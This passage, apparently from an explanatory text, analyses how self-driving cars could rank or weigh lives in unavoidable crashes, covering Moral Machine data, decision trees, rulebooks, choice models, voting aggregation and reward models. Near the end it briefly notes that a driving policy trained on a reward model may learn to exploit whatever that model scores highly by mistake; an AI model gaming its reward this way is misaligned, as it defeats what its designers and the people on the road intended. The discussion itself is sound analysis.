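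The gap for legality is very probably larger than 6 points. The formula makes each gap proportional to the AMCE, and the 25-point gap for age corresponds to a worldwide AMCE of 0.49, so a 6-point gap would correspond to about 0.12. The Moral Machine's AMCE for legality was at least 0.25 in every country with enough respondents, which would make the gap 12 points or more. The child should therefore survive if the software uses all three questions.

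The software may not have time to work through the whole tree before the crash, so Ibrahim and colleagues set a deadline at which it stops and uses the totals it has. The car hits the child if the software stops after two questions, but hits the elderly pair if it gets through a third. The outcome then depends on the speed of the processor and the order of the questions, neither of which is morally significant.

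The scores can also put pets ahead of a person, even though the preference for humans over pets was the strongest of the nine in the Moral Machine. Several dogs in one lane score 32 for being more numerous and 2 for being pets, a total of 34. A lone pedestrian in the other lane scores 1 for being outnumbered and 31 for being human, a total of 32, so the car hits the pedestrian. Ibrahim and colleagues discuss a case like this and blame the deadline, which stopped the tree after two levels. More time wouldn't necessarily help. The software skips any question on which the lanes are equal or the answer is unknown, so it would skip the question of legality if the pedestrian and the dogs were all crossing legally. Questions about social status hardly apply to dogs. If the software skips every remaining question, the dogs still win by 34 to 32.

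Both results occur because "young" is worth 29 points and "elderly" 4 on both the "more" and "fewer" branches. Once the software has asked every question, their order doesn't affect the total. The full tree is therefore an *additive score*, a sum of points for an option's features, in which enough minor features can outweigh a major one. It works like a tree only when the deadline cuts the questions short, because their order then determines which features count.

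### How well did the scored tree do?

Ibrahim and colleagues were mainly interested in conflicts, such as two lanes with equal scores. They adapted three methods for settling them from the Thomas-Kilmann model, a 1974 classification of how people handle disagreements.

*Competing* mainly applies to trees that the deadline has cut short. The software looks ahead to the endpoints that each lane could still have reached and favours the lane with the highest possible score. It also favours the lane that received its score sooner, on the grounds that this lane had fewer conflicts.

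*Avoiding* applies when one lane has no questions left and the other still does, as can happen when one lane contains only pets. The lane with questions left takes priority.

*Accommodating* uses a log of earlier decisions. A lane gives way if the endpoint it reached has a poor record of correct choices, or if the software has chosen that endpoint more often than the one the other lane reached.

A separate procedure handles mixed groups, such as a child and a pensioner in the same lane. If both lanes are mixed, it favours the one with the larger share of high-priority characters.

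Some of these methods have little to do with the people in the road. People don't have a stronger claim to be spared because the software can score their lane faster. The frequency log is even stranger, since someone might die because the software spared similar people in earlier crashes. One could defend this as a way of sharing risk over time, but that would require an argument about fairness, which the Moral Machine's results don't provide.

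The test used 80 randomly generated conflicts in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The software had time to finish the tree in 50 of them, and the deadline stopped it early in the other 30. Ibrahim and colleagues ran each conflict from three distances.

| | Competing | Accommodating | Avoiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full tree (50 conflicts)** | | | |
| Conflicts settled | 68% | 94% | 10% |
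| Correctness | 76% | 64% | 100% |
| Average time | 0.35 s | 0.1 s | 0.08 s |
| **Tree cut short (30 conflicts)** | | | |
| Conflicts settled | 96% | 92% | 12% |
| Correctness | 78% | 67% | 100% |
| Average time | 0.48 s | 0.1 s | 0.08 s |

At least one method settled 97% of the conflicts in the first group and all of those in the second. The methods were also mostly fast enough. At the shortest distance, 15 metres, the software had a limit of 0.45 seconds. Only the "competing" method exceeded it, when the tree was cut short.

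Ibrahim and colleagues calculated the correctness figures by counting how many of their own top nine priorities each decision satisfied. A high figure therefore shows only that a method agrees with the ranking it came from. They did not ask anyone whether the decisions were right, and they give no figure for choosing a lane at random, which would show how much better than chance 64% is.

The paper's headline result is an average accuracy of 80%, with the three methods weighted equally. One method, avoiding, scored 100% but settled only about a tenth of the conflicts. Weighting each method by the number of conflicts it settled lowers the average to about 72%.

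### Learning a tree from judged cases

A program can also choose the questions itself. It needs a set of cases that people have already judged, and it looks for the questions that best separate one verdict from the other. A common measure of how well a question does this is *Gini impurity*:

$$G = 1 - \sum_{k} p_k^2$$

where p_k is the share of cases in a group that received verdict k. A group in which all the verdicts agree has an impurity of 0. With two possible verdicts, an even split gives the maximum of 0.5.

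Take ten invented dilemmas, each with a larger group in one lane and a smaller group in the other. The respondents would spare the larger group in six and the smaller group in four, so the impurity at the start is 1 − (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.48. The program compares two questions it could ask first:

| Question | Answer | Spare larger group | Spare smaller group | Impurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is only the smaller group crossing legally? | Yes | 1 | 3 | 0.375 |
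| | No | 5 | 1 | 0.278 |
| Is the smaller group younger? | Yes | 2 | 3 | 0.480 |
| | No | 4 | 1 | 0.320 |

It then averages the impurities for each question, weighting each branch by its number of cases. For legality the average is 0.4 × 0.375 + 0.6 × 0.278 = 0.317, and for age it is 0.5 × 0.480 + 0.5 × 0.320 = 0.40. Legality reduces the impurity more, so it becomes the first question. If the tree stopped there, each branch would adopt the majority verdict of its cases. In the running example only the child is crossing legally, so the case falls on the "yes" branch and the tree would spare the child by three verdicts to one.

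The program usually then looks for the best next question on each branch separately. This lets the effect of one factor depend on another, which Ibrahim and colleagues' equal scores do not allow. In the invented data used earlier to explain the AMCE, the strength of the preference for the young depended on the signal. A learned tree can include a question about age on one signal branch and omit it on the other, or give the two branches different endpoints.

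However, each added question leaves fewer cases on each branch. Here the "yes" branch has only four, and another question or two would leave branches that depend on a single answer. Such a tree reproduces the cases it was built from, including any chance patterns, and may do badly on new ones. Programmers can limit the number of questions or require a minimum number of cases on each branch, but the tree then loses some of the finer distinctions people made.

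Singh, Murzello and colleagues collected data for models of this kind in *An investigation of supervised machine learning models for predicting drivers' ethical decisions*. They showed 204 people in North America, aged either 18 to 30 or at least 65, video clips from a driving simulator under varying time pressure. The models were meant to predict what the participants would decide when a car met a pedestrian. The method is familiar enough to be a textbook exercise. In Packt's *Standard explanation of autopilot decision trees*, readers build a tree that reproduces a self-driving car's trolley problem.

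Some learned trees in crash-response rules predict outcomes rather than represent preferences. *Autonomous Vehicle Cost Prediction Based Decision Making Framework For Unavoidable Collisions* trains one to predict how severe the injuries from a collision would be. The designers supplied the moral part by choosing two principles, egoism and utilitarianism. Unlike a tree that predicts verdicts, which can only be checked against more verdicts, this kind can be checked against accident records.

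### Strict rankings

A designer who wants to prevent minor features from outweighing a major one can use a *lexicographic order*, a strict ranking in which a lower priority counts only when all higher ones are tied. Dictionaries order words this way, with the second letter mattering only if the first letters match. As a decision tree, the ranking becomes a single chain of questions, each comparing the two lanes on one priority. The tree stops at the first question where one lane is better.

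If the number of people comes first, the first question decides the running example. The car spares the two elderly people and hits the child, and neither age nor the signal can change that. A deadline can't reverse the decision either, because later questions matter only when the lanes tie on the earlier ones.

The outcome then depends heavily on which priority comes first. Under a strict ranking with number first, the car would kill one person to spare several dogs, while with species first it would spare the person even against a thousand dogs. Survey results offer weak support for any such absolute priority. If everyone ranked number strictly first, Moral Machine respondents would have spared the larger group every time, but they did so in 69% to 80% of cases, depending on the country.

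Weights can imitate a strict ranking under some conditions. If every priority is a yes-or-no matter, each weight only has to exceed the sum of all the weights below it:

$$w_i > \sum_{j > i} w_j$$

Weights of 4, 2 and 1 meet this condition, since 4 is more than 2 + 1. The gaps of 31, 29 and 25 that Ibrahim and colleagues report do not meet it, because any two of them add up to more than the third.

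A ranking is harder to express as weights when a priority is a matter of degree, such as impact speed. Even the slightest improvement on the higher priority would have to outweigh any improvement on the lower one, and no finite weight guarantees that. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, note that weights equivalent to a ranking don't exist in general. They also consider ordinary weights hard to tune, because the right values vary greatly between driving scenarios.

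A planner usually takes the priorities one at a time. It finds the best achievable result on the first priority, keeps only the manoeuvres that achieve it, and looks for the best of those on the second. Each added priority makes this take longer, and the car has only a fraction of a second to decide. Halder and colleagues instead round the size of each violation to one of a limited number of levels and combine the levels into a single number, with the highest priority in the leading digits.

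Suppose there are two priorities, each with eight levels from 0 to 7, and the planner minimises 8a + b, where a is the level on the higher priority and b is the level on the lower. The planner prefers a manoeuvre with a = 2 and b = 7, which scores 23, to one with a = 3 and b = 0, which scores 24. A difference of one level on the higher priority always outweighs any difference on the lower.

The rounding has a moral effect as well as a practical one, because differences too small to reach the next level count as ties. Without it, a strict ranking would allow any amount of harm on the second priority for a trivial improvement on the first. Somebody has to decide how big the levels should be.

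In 2020, Hong Wang and colleagues applied a strict ranking to collisions. Their controller, as Li and Okhrin describe it in *Learning to Drive Ethically* (2025), ranks road users by priority and adjusts the car's path to reduce the risk to each in that order. Li and Okhrin observe that such controllers can offer verifiable safety guarantees but often need careful tuning and depend on policies fixed in advance. Li and Okhrin's own system instead learns to reduce a weighted measure of risk to all road users.

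### One set of concerns, five rankings

Whose ranking should the car use? Millan Blanquel (2021), in *Ethical decision system for autonomous vehicles in unavoidable accident scenarios*, proposes letting the car's user choose. The thesis defines eight ethical concerns and ranks them under five moral theories. The user picks a theory on the dashboard screen, and the car follows it within whatever limits the law sets. Only the top four places differ:

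| Rank | Utilitarian | Distributive justice | Kantian | Altruist | Egoist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harm the fewest people | Least damage to people | People outside the car | People outside the car | Passengers |
| 2 | Least damage to people | Harm the fewest people | Harm the fewest people | Passengers | People outside the car |
| 3 | Passengers (tied) | Passengers (tied) | Passengers | Harm the fewest people | Harm the fewest people |
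| 4 | People outside the car (tied) | People outside the car (tied) | Least damage to people | Least damage to people | Least damage to people |

Below these, every theory ranks vehicles with people in them, then children or incapacitated people inside the car, then animals, then objects. "Least damage" concerns how badly any one person is hurt, so it would favour injuring two people over killing one. The egoist ranking applies only when there are as many passengers as people outside, because Millan Blanquel does not accept valuing one life above several.

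A car's behavior in a crash can depend on which of the five rankings it uses. In one simulated crash, the utilitarian car held its course and hit one person, while the Kantian and altruist cars steered left to avoid the pedestrians. The altruist car did so even though turning was more dangerous for its passengers.

In the running example, however, all five rankings give the same answer. Everyone at risk is outside the car and would die if hit, so the options are tied on every concern except the number of people. The car therefore kills the child whichever theory the user has chosen. Millan Blanquel left out pedestrians' personal characteristics to avoid discrimination, and traffic signals aren't among the eight concerns either. This choice of features narrowed the possible answers before any theory was applied.

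When Millan Blanquel turned the rankings into working software, he replaced part of the order with the sum of two scores, a priority score for what the car would hit and a severity score for the type of crash. The priority scores are 0.4 for pedestrians, 0.3 for vehicles, 0.2 for animals and 0.1 for objects. The severity scores come from American accident statistics and never exceed 0.17.

If the car hits only one thing, the sum happens to preserve the ranking. Hitting a pedestrian scores 0.4 + 0.17 = 0.57, while the worst crash with another vehicle scores 0.3 + 0.17 = 0.47 and the mildest 0.31. An animal scores 0.25, and no object scores more than 0.20. The priority scores are far enough apart that severity only affects the order of crashes of the same kind.

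Under the distributive-justice setting, the software multiplies this total by the number of people harmed, so a large enough difference in that number can override the order. Some of the severity values in the thesis are also hard to believe. For example, a head-on crash between vehicles is rated 0.010, lower than a sideswipe at 0.027.

### Rulebooks

A strict ranking requires the designer to decide which priority comes first in every pair. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe a looser arrangement called a *rulebook*, which they used on nuTonomy's self-driving cars. A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority that may have gaps. One rule can outrank another, or the two can be equal in rank. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) spells out a third possibility, that two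 rules can be incomparable, meaning the rulebook does not specify which matters more.

Each rule measures how badly a possible outcome violates it, with 0 for full compliance. A speed-limit rule might count the seconds the car spends above 45 km/h. A rule against hitting people might measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so a car that can't avoid a collision would still slow down as much as possible. Censi and colleagues designed their rules this way because a plain ban gives no guidance once the car has to break it.

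Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule on which x does worse, there is a higher-ranked rule on which x does better. If every rule ranks above or below every other rule, this definition produces the lexicographic order. Otherwise, some outcomes may be impossible to compare.

In the running example, suppose that one rule counts deaths and another counts deaths among people crossing legally. Hitting lane A causes two deaths, neither of a legal crosser. Hitting lane B causes one death, of a legal crosser. Lane A is worse on the first rule and lane B on the second, so if neither rule outranks the other, the two outcomes can't be compared. Giving the rules equal rank doesn't change this by itself, but it lets the designer merge them into a weighted sum. Censi and colleagues permit such sums only between rules of equal rank, which prevents lower-ranked rules from overriding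 higher-ranked ones.

The researchers tested an unavoidable collision on a modified Renault Zoe. The car was travelling on the left at 9.5 m/s when its planner received false data showing two vehicles about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both approaching at 1 m/s. Braking was capped at 3.5 m/s², so the car needed 9.5² / (2 × 3.5) ≈ 12.9 metres to stop and couldn't have stopped in time even if the other vehicles had been stationary.

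When the planner had a single rule against collisions, with violations measured by impact speed, it swerved into the opposite lane because the longer path gave the car more room to slow down. The researchers then split the rule in two and gave avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault priority over avoiding those somebody else caused. Now the planner kept to its lane and hit the vehicle driving on the wrong side of the road, accepting a faster impact to avoid being at fault. A lawyer might approve of that ranking, but someone concerned only with reducing injuries would not.

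nuTonomy's production software had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups, including rare cases such as not scaring farm animals. They put human safety at the top and regarded the order of everything else as open to discussion.

Gaps in the order suit a regulator who wants to fix a few priorities and leave the rest to manufacturers, but they are less convenient for a planner, which must produce one path. Halder and colleagues point out that a rulebook can leave several solutions that cannot be compared, so something else has to select among them. At nuTonomy, developers resolved the ambiguities until every priority had a definite place. Censi and colleagues argued that engineers should not make the most important of these choices, and that national and global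 regulations should set the priorities for safety and liability after an informed public debate.

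## How do weighted scores combine many people's answers?

A weighted score gives each feature a number, whereas rankings and rulebooks need somebody to put the priorities in order. Researchers can estimate these numbers from people's answers, usually from *pairwise comparisons*, which are judgements about which of two options is better. Each answer to a Moral Machine dilemma is one such comparison.

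### The logistic choice model

The standard model scores each option by multiplying its features by their weights and adding up the results. It then turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-w\cdot(x_A-x_B)}}$$

Here x_A and x_B are the features of the two options, and w is the list of weights. Statisticians call this S-shaped curve the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Sütfeld and colleagues used the same curve for their virtual drivers, with one value for each obstacle. Calculating the value from features lets the model score groups that nobody has judged.

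Suppose that sparing a person is worth 1.0, with 0.7 extra for a child, 0.4 less for an elderly person and 0.3 less for anyone crossing on red. With these invented weights, the running example looks like this:

| | Spare lane A (two elderly, red light) | Spare lane B (one child, green light) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2 × 1.0 = 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Children | 0 | 0.7 |
| Elderly | 2 × −0.4 = −0.8 | 0 |
| On red | 2 × −0.3 = −0.6 | 0 |
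| Score | 0.6 | 1.7 |

The gap is 1.1, so the model predicts that 75% of answers would favour the child. A car that used these weights would take the option with the higher score, so it would spare the child every time, even though the other 25% of answers would favour the alternative.

With four pensioners in lane A, that lane scores 1.2 and the prediction for the child falls to 62%. With six, it scores 1.8 and the car hits the child. The score is additive, like the one in Ibrahim and colleagues' tree.

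Researchers estimate the weights by finding the values that make the recorded answers most probable. If three out of four respondents spare the child in the running example, the best-fitting gap in scores is ln 3, or about 1.1. But researchers can't tell from that case alone how much of the gap comes from age, numbers or the signal, so the dilemmas have to vary these factors separately.

The weights can also describe the data more simply than an AMCE does. In the invented survey used earlier to explain the AMCE, constant weights of 1.28 for youth and 0.92 for legality reproduce both results, even though the effect of age seemed to depend heavily on the signal. A younger group on green scores 1.28 + 0.92 = 2.20, which gives 90%, and one on red scores 1.28 − 0.92 = 0.36, which gives 59%. The curve flattens near 0% and 100%, so the same weight changes the probability less when respondents already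 lean strongly one way.

### Learning about a person from eight answers

A Moral Machine session has only 13 dilemmas, too few to estimate a separate weight for each of 20 characters. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) reduces this problem in two ways.

First, 18 abstract dimensions, such as "female", "old", "doctor" and "non-human", describe the characters and their situation. A female doctor's value is the sum of the weights for being human, female and a doctor, so an answer about any other woman or doctor also helps estimate her value.

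Second, they assume that people in a group, such as a country, have similar values. Each person's weights come from a bell-shaped (normal) distribution around the group's average:

$$w_i \sim \text{Normal}(w^g, \Sigma^g)$$

In this formula w_i is one person's list of weights, w^g is the group's average, and Σ^g records how much people differ and which weights tend to go together. The model estimates all of these at once. Someone who values infants highly probably values pregnant women highly too, so a person's answers about infants can help the model estimate their weight for pregnant women.

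Suppose the group's average weight for a child is 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The estimate from one respondent's answers alone is 1.5, with a standard error of 1.0 because they answered few dilemmas. The model averages the two figures, counting each in proportion to one over its variance, which is 4 for the group and 1 for the respondent. The result is about (4 × 0.5 + 1 × 1.5) / 5 = 0.7. If the respondent had answered more dilemmas, the result would be closer to 1.5.

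Kim and colleagues tested the model on groups of 4 to 128 respondents drawn from a pool of 10,000. They fitted it to each person's first eight answers and predicted the other five. They compared it with three simpler models: one set of weights per character for everybody, one set of abstract weights for everybody, and separate weights for each person with no group. Their model did better than the simpler ones and improved steadily as the group grew. The model with separate weights didn't improve, because it didn't use other people's answers. The paper shows these results in a graph without percentages, so it supports the ranking of the models better than any particular level of accuracy.

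In *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*, Sivill (2019) rebuilt the model on a different dataset, Faulhaber and colleagues' driving data, and reports 82% accuracy. Some of those choices were easy to predict, because almost every driver avoided hitting the larger group when the alternative was a single adult.

Kim and colleagues checked the model against response times. They fitted it to 22,451 judgements by 1,727 Americans and found that people took longer over dilemmas that the model rated close to 50–50. The model was not fitted to the timings, so this suggests that its scores reflect how hard people find a choice as well as what they choose.

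The assumption about groups is harder to defend. Sivill asks whether moral values cluster around a norm, with few people far from it. In simulations from *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning* (Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger, 2020), a neural network predicted choices better when the weights did not follow a normal distribution. The assumption also disadvantages anyone with unusual views because, as in the example above, the model moves that person's estimated weights towards the group's average before anyone combines different people's preferences.

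### A vote among 1.3 million models

Kim's model predicts what people would choose but doesn't determine what the car should do when they disagree. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) propose a four-step system that settles such disagreements by a vote among models of the voters.

Weighted scores are built from comparisons, in which a person chooses between two options. "A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making" used 18,254,285 comparisons from the Moral Machine, made by 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each. Each option has 22 features: the number of each of the 20 types of character, whether the characters are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally. The paper added the total number of characters as a 23rd feature.

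Next they learn a separate set of weights for each voter. They use the cumulative normal curve instead of the logistic one:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \Phi\big(\beta\cdot(x_A-x_B)\big)$$

Φ is the cumulative normal curve and β is the voter's list of weights. The normal and logistic curves have nearly the same shape but different scales, so a probability of 75% corresponds to a gap of 0.67 in this model and 1.1 in the logistic model.

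The third step averages the voters' weights to produce one summary model. The researchers do this in advance because a car in an emergency has no time to run 1.3 million models. Ideally, the summary model would reproduce the full range of votes on any set of options, but they found no straightforward way to compute one. They settled for matching the voters' average score for each option, which averaging the weights achieves.

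In the last step, the car scores its available options with the averaged weights and chooses the one with the highest score. It would do this only if every technical way of avoiding the crash had failed and the law had not settled which option to choose.

### What the guarantee covers

Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the choice of voting method hardly matters in the fourth step, although different methods can generally pick different winners from the same ballots. They show that the highest-scoring option wins, or ties for the win, under any method that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never penalises an option for moving up in a voter's ranking. Such methods include picking the option with the most first places and the Borda count, which gives an option more points the higher each voter ranks it.

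In the summary model, if option A scores at least as high as option B, any ranking that puts A above B is at least as probable as the same ranking with A and B swapped. The proof relies on this property, which implies that no method that meets the conditions can choose B without also choosing A.

A second theorem shows that the system's choices stay consistent when an option is removed. Suppose the car can brake, steer left or steer right, and the system picks "left". If steering right turns out to be impossible, the system will still pick "left" over braking. The theorem covers the Borda count and one other method, though Noothigattu and colleagues show that neither has this property for votes in general.

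But the votes in both theorems come from the summary model, which represents everyone as having the same average weights plus some random variation. This averaging has already removed most of the real disagreement, and the theorems don't show that it was the right way to handle it.

In an invented example with five voters, three prefer sparing the child, with a score gap of 0.2 each, and two prefer sparing the elderly pair, with a gap of 1.0 each. A majority vote would spare the child, three to two. The average gap is (3 × 0.2 − 2 × 1.0) / 5 = −0.28, so the summary model spares the pair. Voters with larger gaps count for more, but a larger gap doesn't necessarily mean a stronger feeling, because nobody asked the voters how strongly they felt. In this kind of model, a voter has large weights if their answers fit a consistent pattern, which may reflect a simple view of the problem as much as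 a strong one.

To test how often averaging voters' models changes the winner, Noothigattu and colleagues compared the summary model's choice with a Borda count among the individual models on 3,000 test dilemmas. The two agreed 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten, so averaging greatly increases speed while rarely changing the winner.

The 98.2% figure measures agreement between two sets of learned models, not the share of human answers that the system predicts. Both sets could be wrong about what people think. With about 14 answers per voter and 22 features, many different sets of weights may fit a voter's answers perfectly. In simulations, the researchers created 20 artificial voters with known weights and checked how often the learned weights produced the same winner as the true ones. With 20 features and 30 comparisons per voter, the winners matched 74.6% of the time.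 Real Moral Machine voters gave fewer than half as many answers.

The researchers expect much of the error to cancel out across so many voters. This is plausible for random mistakes, but not for shared biases. They also note that Kim's method, which learns about individuals and groups together, predicts comparisons more accurately. Another remedy is to ask fewer people more questions. In a related project on distributing donated food in Pittsburgh, many participants made as many as 100 comparisons, and the models of their preferences predicted about 90% of their answers.

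### What averaging does to minorities

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examine the averaging step for a population of two groups with different values. They assume everyone within a group has the same weights, and they scale each person's weights to the same overall size so that nobody gains influence by having larger ones.

Suppose 70% of people care only about how many people the car spares, and 30% care only about how many legal crossers it spares. The averaged weights are 0.7 per person and an extra 0.3 per legal crosser. In the running example, where these voters ignore age, sparing the pair scores 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 and sparing the child scores 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.0, so the majority's choice wins. If instead four people are crossing on red and three on green, sparing the four scores 2.8 and sparing the three scores 2.1 + 0.9 = 3.0. The minority's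 choice wins because the groups differ by three legal crossers but only one person.

How often does the minority win in general? One can picture each group's weights as an arrow, with the angle between the arrows showing how much the groups disagree. The angle is 0° if they always agree, 180° if they never do and 90° in the example above. Among all the choices on which the groups disagree, the minority wins this share:

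$$\frac{\text{angle between the average and the majority}}{\text{angle between the minority and the majority}}$$

For a minority of 30%, the formula gives:

| Angle between groups | Choices on which they disagree | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |

The minority always wins less than its 30% share. It does worst when the groups disagree most, and at 180° it never wins. When the groups want opposite things, the minority's weights mostly cancel part of the majority's without changing which option scores highest.

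Whether this is unfair depends on the alternative. A simple majority vote on each dilemma, the most familiar democratic method, would give the minority nothing, so averaging treats it better. The exact percentages also depend on the assumption that differences between options are equally likely in every direction, which won't be true of real crashes. In the example, the legal crossers in a lane can never outnumber the people in it.

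A harder problem arises if people report their weights strategically. Feffer and colleagues prove that, whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that makes the average match its own true preferences. In the example, the majority could claim a weight of 0.90 for numbers and −0.43 for legal crossing, as if it wanted cars to hit people who cross legally. The average weight for legal crossing is then 0.7 × (−0.43) + 0.3 × 1, or about zero, so the minority's concern no longer affects the rule.

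Whenever the game has a stable outcome (a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, in which neither group can gain by changing its report), the majority wins every dispute. No such outcome exists if the groups are close in size and want nearly opposite things. Moral Machine visitors had little reason to answer strategically, since they judged individual dilemmas on a website that controlled no cars. They might have a reason if a regulator announced that a survey would set the rule for real vehicles.

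Feffer and colleagues consider two replacements for the average. One takes the median of each weight separately. No individual can gain by lying under this method, but in the two-group case the majority's weights are always the median, so the minority never wins. The other, called randomised dictatorship, picks one person at random and uses that person's weights. This removes the reason to lie and gives a 30% minority a 30% chance of deciding. Critics say it leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone who wasn't picked, which is a serious objection if one draw determines how every car behaves. A new draw for each crash, much like Németh's lottery, would spread the risk but make the car's behaviour unpredictable.

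No voting method removes these trade-offs, and Feffer and colleagues recommend that people discuss their disagreements as well as having software combine their answers. How much the trade-offs matter for crash decisions depends on how far apart people's preferences are. Awad and colleagues found that no demographic split reversed any of the nine average preferences, so the average preferences of men and women, for example, are unlikely to be near 180° apart. Individuals within each group may still disagree a good deal.

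### Ethical goal functions

A Dutch study, *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* (Gros, Kester and colleagues, 2025), measured that disagreement. The researchers set out to build a scoring formula, which they call an ethical goal function, that a car could use to compare actions. They recruited 89 people on a university campus and kept the data from 87 after attention checks. Most were students, and 80% were between 18 and 24.

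Participants read text descriptions of two possible actions and chose one, or chose neither. Each action had a level from one to four on six attributes:

- physical harm
- psychological harm
- how responsible the victim was for the danger
- how much of a full life the victim had already lived
- whether the car broke the law
- environmental harm

Each person saw 24 of the 30 scenarios. In the 12 "critical" scenarios, the victim would be severely injured or killed. In the other 18, the worst physical outcome was a minor injury.

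The formula has two stages. If one action risks severe injury or death and the other doesn't, the car takes the safer one. Otherwise it compares weighted scores, using one set of weights for critical scenarios and another for the rest. The researchers added the first stage, a small lexicographic order, because physical harm had dominated every other attribute in their pilot study.

They estimated the weights with a multinomial logit model, which extends the logistic formula to more than two options. The table shows how much an action's score changes when one attribute gets worse, calculated from the weights that Gros and colleagues published:

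| Attribute | Critical scenarios | Non-critical scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | −1.15 (severe injury to death) | −1.12 (no harm to minor injury) |
| Psychological harm | −0.55 (moderate distress to severe trauma) | −2.01 (no distress to severe trauma) |
| Responsibility (victim fully responsible to not responsible) | −1.89 | −0.49 |
| Age (victim over 80 to child) | −1.30 | −0.32 |
| Legality (legal to severe violation) | −1.87 | −1.01 |
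| Environment (minimal to high impact) | −0.60 | −0.66 |

Some of these numbers would lead a car to make startling choices. In critical scenarios, causing death instead of severe injury counts 1.15 points against an option, while harming someone who was not responsible instead of someone who was counts 1.89. Other things being equal, the car would therefore kill a person who ran into the road without looking rather than severely injure one on a crossing. Even a minor infraction counts 1.71 points, so if briefly entering a bus lane would leave someone severely injured instead of dead, the car would stay in its lane and kill them. The first stage doesn't prevent either result, because it puts severe injury and death in the same group.

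The participants probably didn't want this. All of them said cars should always consider physical harm, while only 13% said the same of legality and 21% thought legality should never count. The weights are also imprecise. The standard errors for responsibility and legality are around 0.4, and some levels are in a strange order. For instance, a minor infraction carries a larger penalty than a moderate one, and harming an adult aged 20 to 49 carries a larger penalty than harming a child.

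The six attributes don't include the number of victims. In the running example, if crossing on red makes the elderly pair fully responsible and both are over 80, the penalty for hitting the child is 1.89 + 1.30 = 3.19 points higher than for hitting them. The logistic formula turns this into a 96% chance that a participant would spare the child, and it would give the same result for 20 pensioners. Saving more people was among the strongest preferences in the Moral Machine and persisted when Bigman and Gray changed the format, so the omission is a large one for a formula meant to guide a car.

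Gros and colleagues tested the model five times, each time fitting it to four fifths of the data and predicting the rest. On average it correctly predicted 63.8% of the choices between the two actions, compared with 50% for guessing. Before this test they removed or merged attribute levels whose weights were too closely correlated to separate, which left about 14 parameters in each model. The 63.8% is therefore the accuracy of a simpler model than the one with the published weights.

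The result is lower than the 91.6% that Sütfeld and colleagues achieved with virtual drivers, but predicting that somebody will hit a traffic cone instead of a child is much easier than predicting how they will weigh a victim's age against a traffic violation. Disagreement between people also limits how well any single set of weights can predict their answers. The participants' agreement was 0.29 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, even though most were young people from one university.

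Some of the error may come from the formula's additive form. Several participants said that a victim's responsibility mattered less to them if the victim was a child, and the formula can't express this because it gives responsibility the same weight at every age.

Gros and colleagues present the study as a test of feasibility and don't claim that their weights represent Dutch society. They plan to show people the formula's decisions in simulated traffic, explain them, and revise the formula based on people's responses. They also suggest estimating separate goal functions for groups of people who agree with one another. Separate functions would probably predict people's answers better, but somebody would still have to decide which group's function a car should use.

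## What happens when a model learns the preferences from examples?

An additive formula like Gros's can give a victim's responsibility less weight when the victim is a child only if someone adds a term for that combination. A neural network can learn such combinations from people's answers without anyone listing them beforehand.

In *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, Goel, Das and Chopra (2026) trained a small network on Moral Machine decisions. Given the characters in each group, it estimates the probability that a respondent would prefer one outcome to the other. The network correctly predicted 77% of the choices in 1.7 million dilemmas it had not been trained on. A larger version reached only 77.5%, so much of the remaining error probably comes from respondents who disagree with one another. The network also made less use of combinations of characters than it could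 have. When the researchers gave each character a fixed value and added up the values in each group, the higher total matched the network's choice in 92% of dilemmas.

A network like this predicts what people would say but doesn't control the car. Engineers can train a *reward model* on human judgements to score actions, then use those scores to train the system that drives.

### From comparisons to a driving policy

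The other system is a policy, a network that takes in a situation and selects an action. Chatbot developers use the same method and call it reinforcement learning from human feedback.

First, people look at pairs of manoeuvres and pick the better one in each. The reward model scores both manoeuvres, and the logistic formula turns the gap between the scores into a probability P that a person would prefer manoeuvre A. (Statisticians call this use of the formula the Bradley-Terry model.) Training then adjusts the network to reduce its average loss:

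$$L = -\big[\,y \ln P + (1-y)\ln(1-P)\,\big]$$

Here y is 1 if the person preferred A and 0 if not. Suppose that in the running example an untrained reward model gives 0.2 points for sparing the elderly pair and 0 for sparing the child. It predicts a 45% chance that a rater will choose to spare the child. If the rater does, the loss is −ln 0.45 = 0.80, and training raises the child's score and lowers the pair's. Once the child's score is 1.1 points higher than the pair's, the predicted chance is 75% and the loss is 0.29.

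Next, the policy tries actions and the reward model scores them. Suppose the policy starts by choosing each lane half the time, and sparing the child scores 1.1 while sparing the pair scores 0. Sparing the child scores above the average of 0.55, so training makes it more likely. With a typical setting, a common algorithm called proximal policy optimisation removes the incentive to raise a probability by more than a fifth in one round, so 50% would rise to about 60%. After enough rounds, the policy spares the child almost every time.

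Training a policy may take millions of scored attempts, far more than people could judge by hand, so the reward model scores them in place of human raters. The policy may then learn to do whatever the reward model scores highly, including anything it scores highly by mistake.

### Two hundred scenarios and two raters

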